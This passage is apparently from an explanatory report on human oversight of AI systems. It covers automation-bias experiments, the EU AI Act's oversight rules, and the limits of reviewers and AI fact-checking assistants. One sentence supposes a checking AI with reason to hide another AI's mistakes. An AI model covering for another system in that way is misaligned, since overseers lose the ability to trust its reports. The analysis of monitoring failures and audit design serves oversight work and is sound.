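In oversight, however, a human reviewer could be worth keeping even if she lowers average accuracy. An AI that is right 99% of the time may do serious damage in the remaining 1%. A reviewer who catches half of those cases could prevent enough damage to justify wrongly blocking a larger number of harmless outputs.

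### Automation bias in security decisions

Military operators can make serious mistakes by trusting a machine or by ignoring it. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

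Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how ordinary people respond to AI advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

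The researchers combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single score. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. The researchers think this is because a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while people who know more have learned its limits.

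The decline at the top is uncertain because the researchers' statistical model allowed for a single bend in the curve and few people had high scores. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer is also not in itself a mistake. Participants got barely more than half of the practice rounds right, so following an adviser who had supposedly "undergone extensive testing" was often reasonable.

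Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with an AI, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In only the trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

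The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they had also been right in 77% of the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, and had taken the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. They also changed their answers less often whether the advice came from an AI or a person, so part of their advantage may be a general reluctance to change their minds. More encouragingly, they changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the younger members of the public made almost no distinction between the two.

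Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people ignore good advice more often than they follow bad advice. The number of trials casts doubt on this. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice. They count 516, so they seem to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet whose first answer was correct and who kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

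The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. In the flagging example, four harmful outputs get through because of such errors.

### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, policing and medical devices.

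Under the EU AI Act's *Article 14*, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches, 4% would get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but up to 20% could when the same persuasive display misleads both.

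None of this applies yet. The original compliance dates were August 2026 and August 2027, as the European Commission noted when it proposed changes in November 2025. The EU has since postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those that form part of regulated products, according to the law firm VdA.

Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard by itself. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study knew that the model made mistakes, but they still gave the wrong answer on most of the questions the model got wrong.

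### Conditions that real oversight lacks

In the flagging example, the reviewer's employer knows that 20 outputs in 1,000 are harmful and that the assistant finds 80% of them. Real overseers rarely know either number, so they usually cannot tell whether a week with few flags means that the AI behaved well or that the assistant missed the problems.

Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they may be at work. The AI was wrong on a quarter of Recchia and colleagues' questions, and half of the advice about aircraft was wrong. A reviewer who sees one harmful output in fifty has less reason to stay alert. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

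Researchers had an answer key, so they could measure mistakes even if the participants never learned of them. A moderator who approves a harmful answer may hear about it only if a customer complains. She also can't easily tell whether an output she blocked would have done harm, just as a judge never sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

In the debate experiments, one of the two AIs always defended the truth. In real oversight, both could be wrong, or neither might mention the most serious problem. The fact-checking assistants were designed to be accurate, and the experiments gave them no reason to hide another AI's mistakes. An honest assistant can also fail if it is built on the same model as the AI it checks, because both may miss the same mistakes.

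An organisation can recover some of this information by planting harmful outputs among the real ones. If a reviewer and her assistant catch 30 of 50 planted outputs, their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Telling her which ones she missed also gives her feedback. Rechecking a random sample of unflagged outputs is less efficient. If four of 935 unflagged outputs are harmful, a sample of 100 would include none of them about two-thirds of the time. But planted outputs test only for the kinds of harm somebody thought of, so the organisation still needs some random checks to find other kinds.
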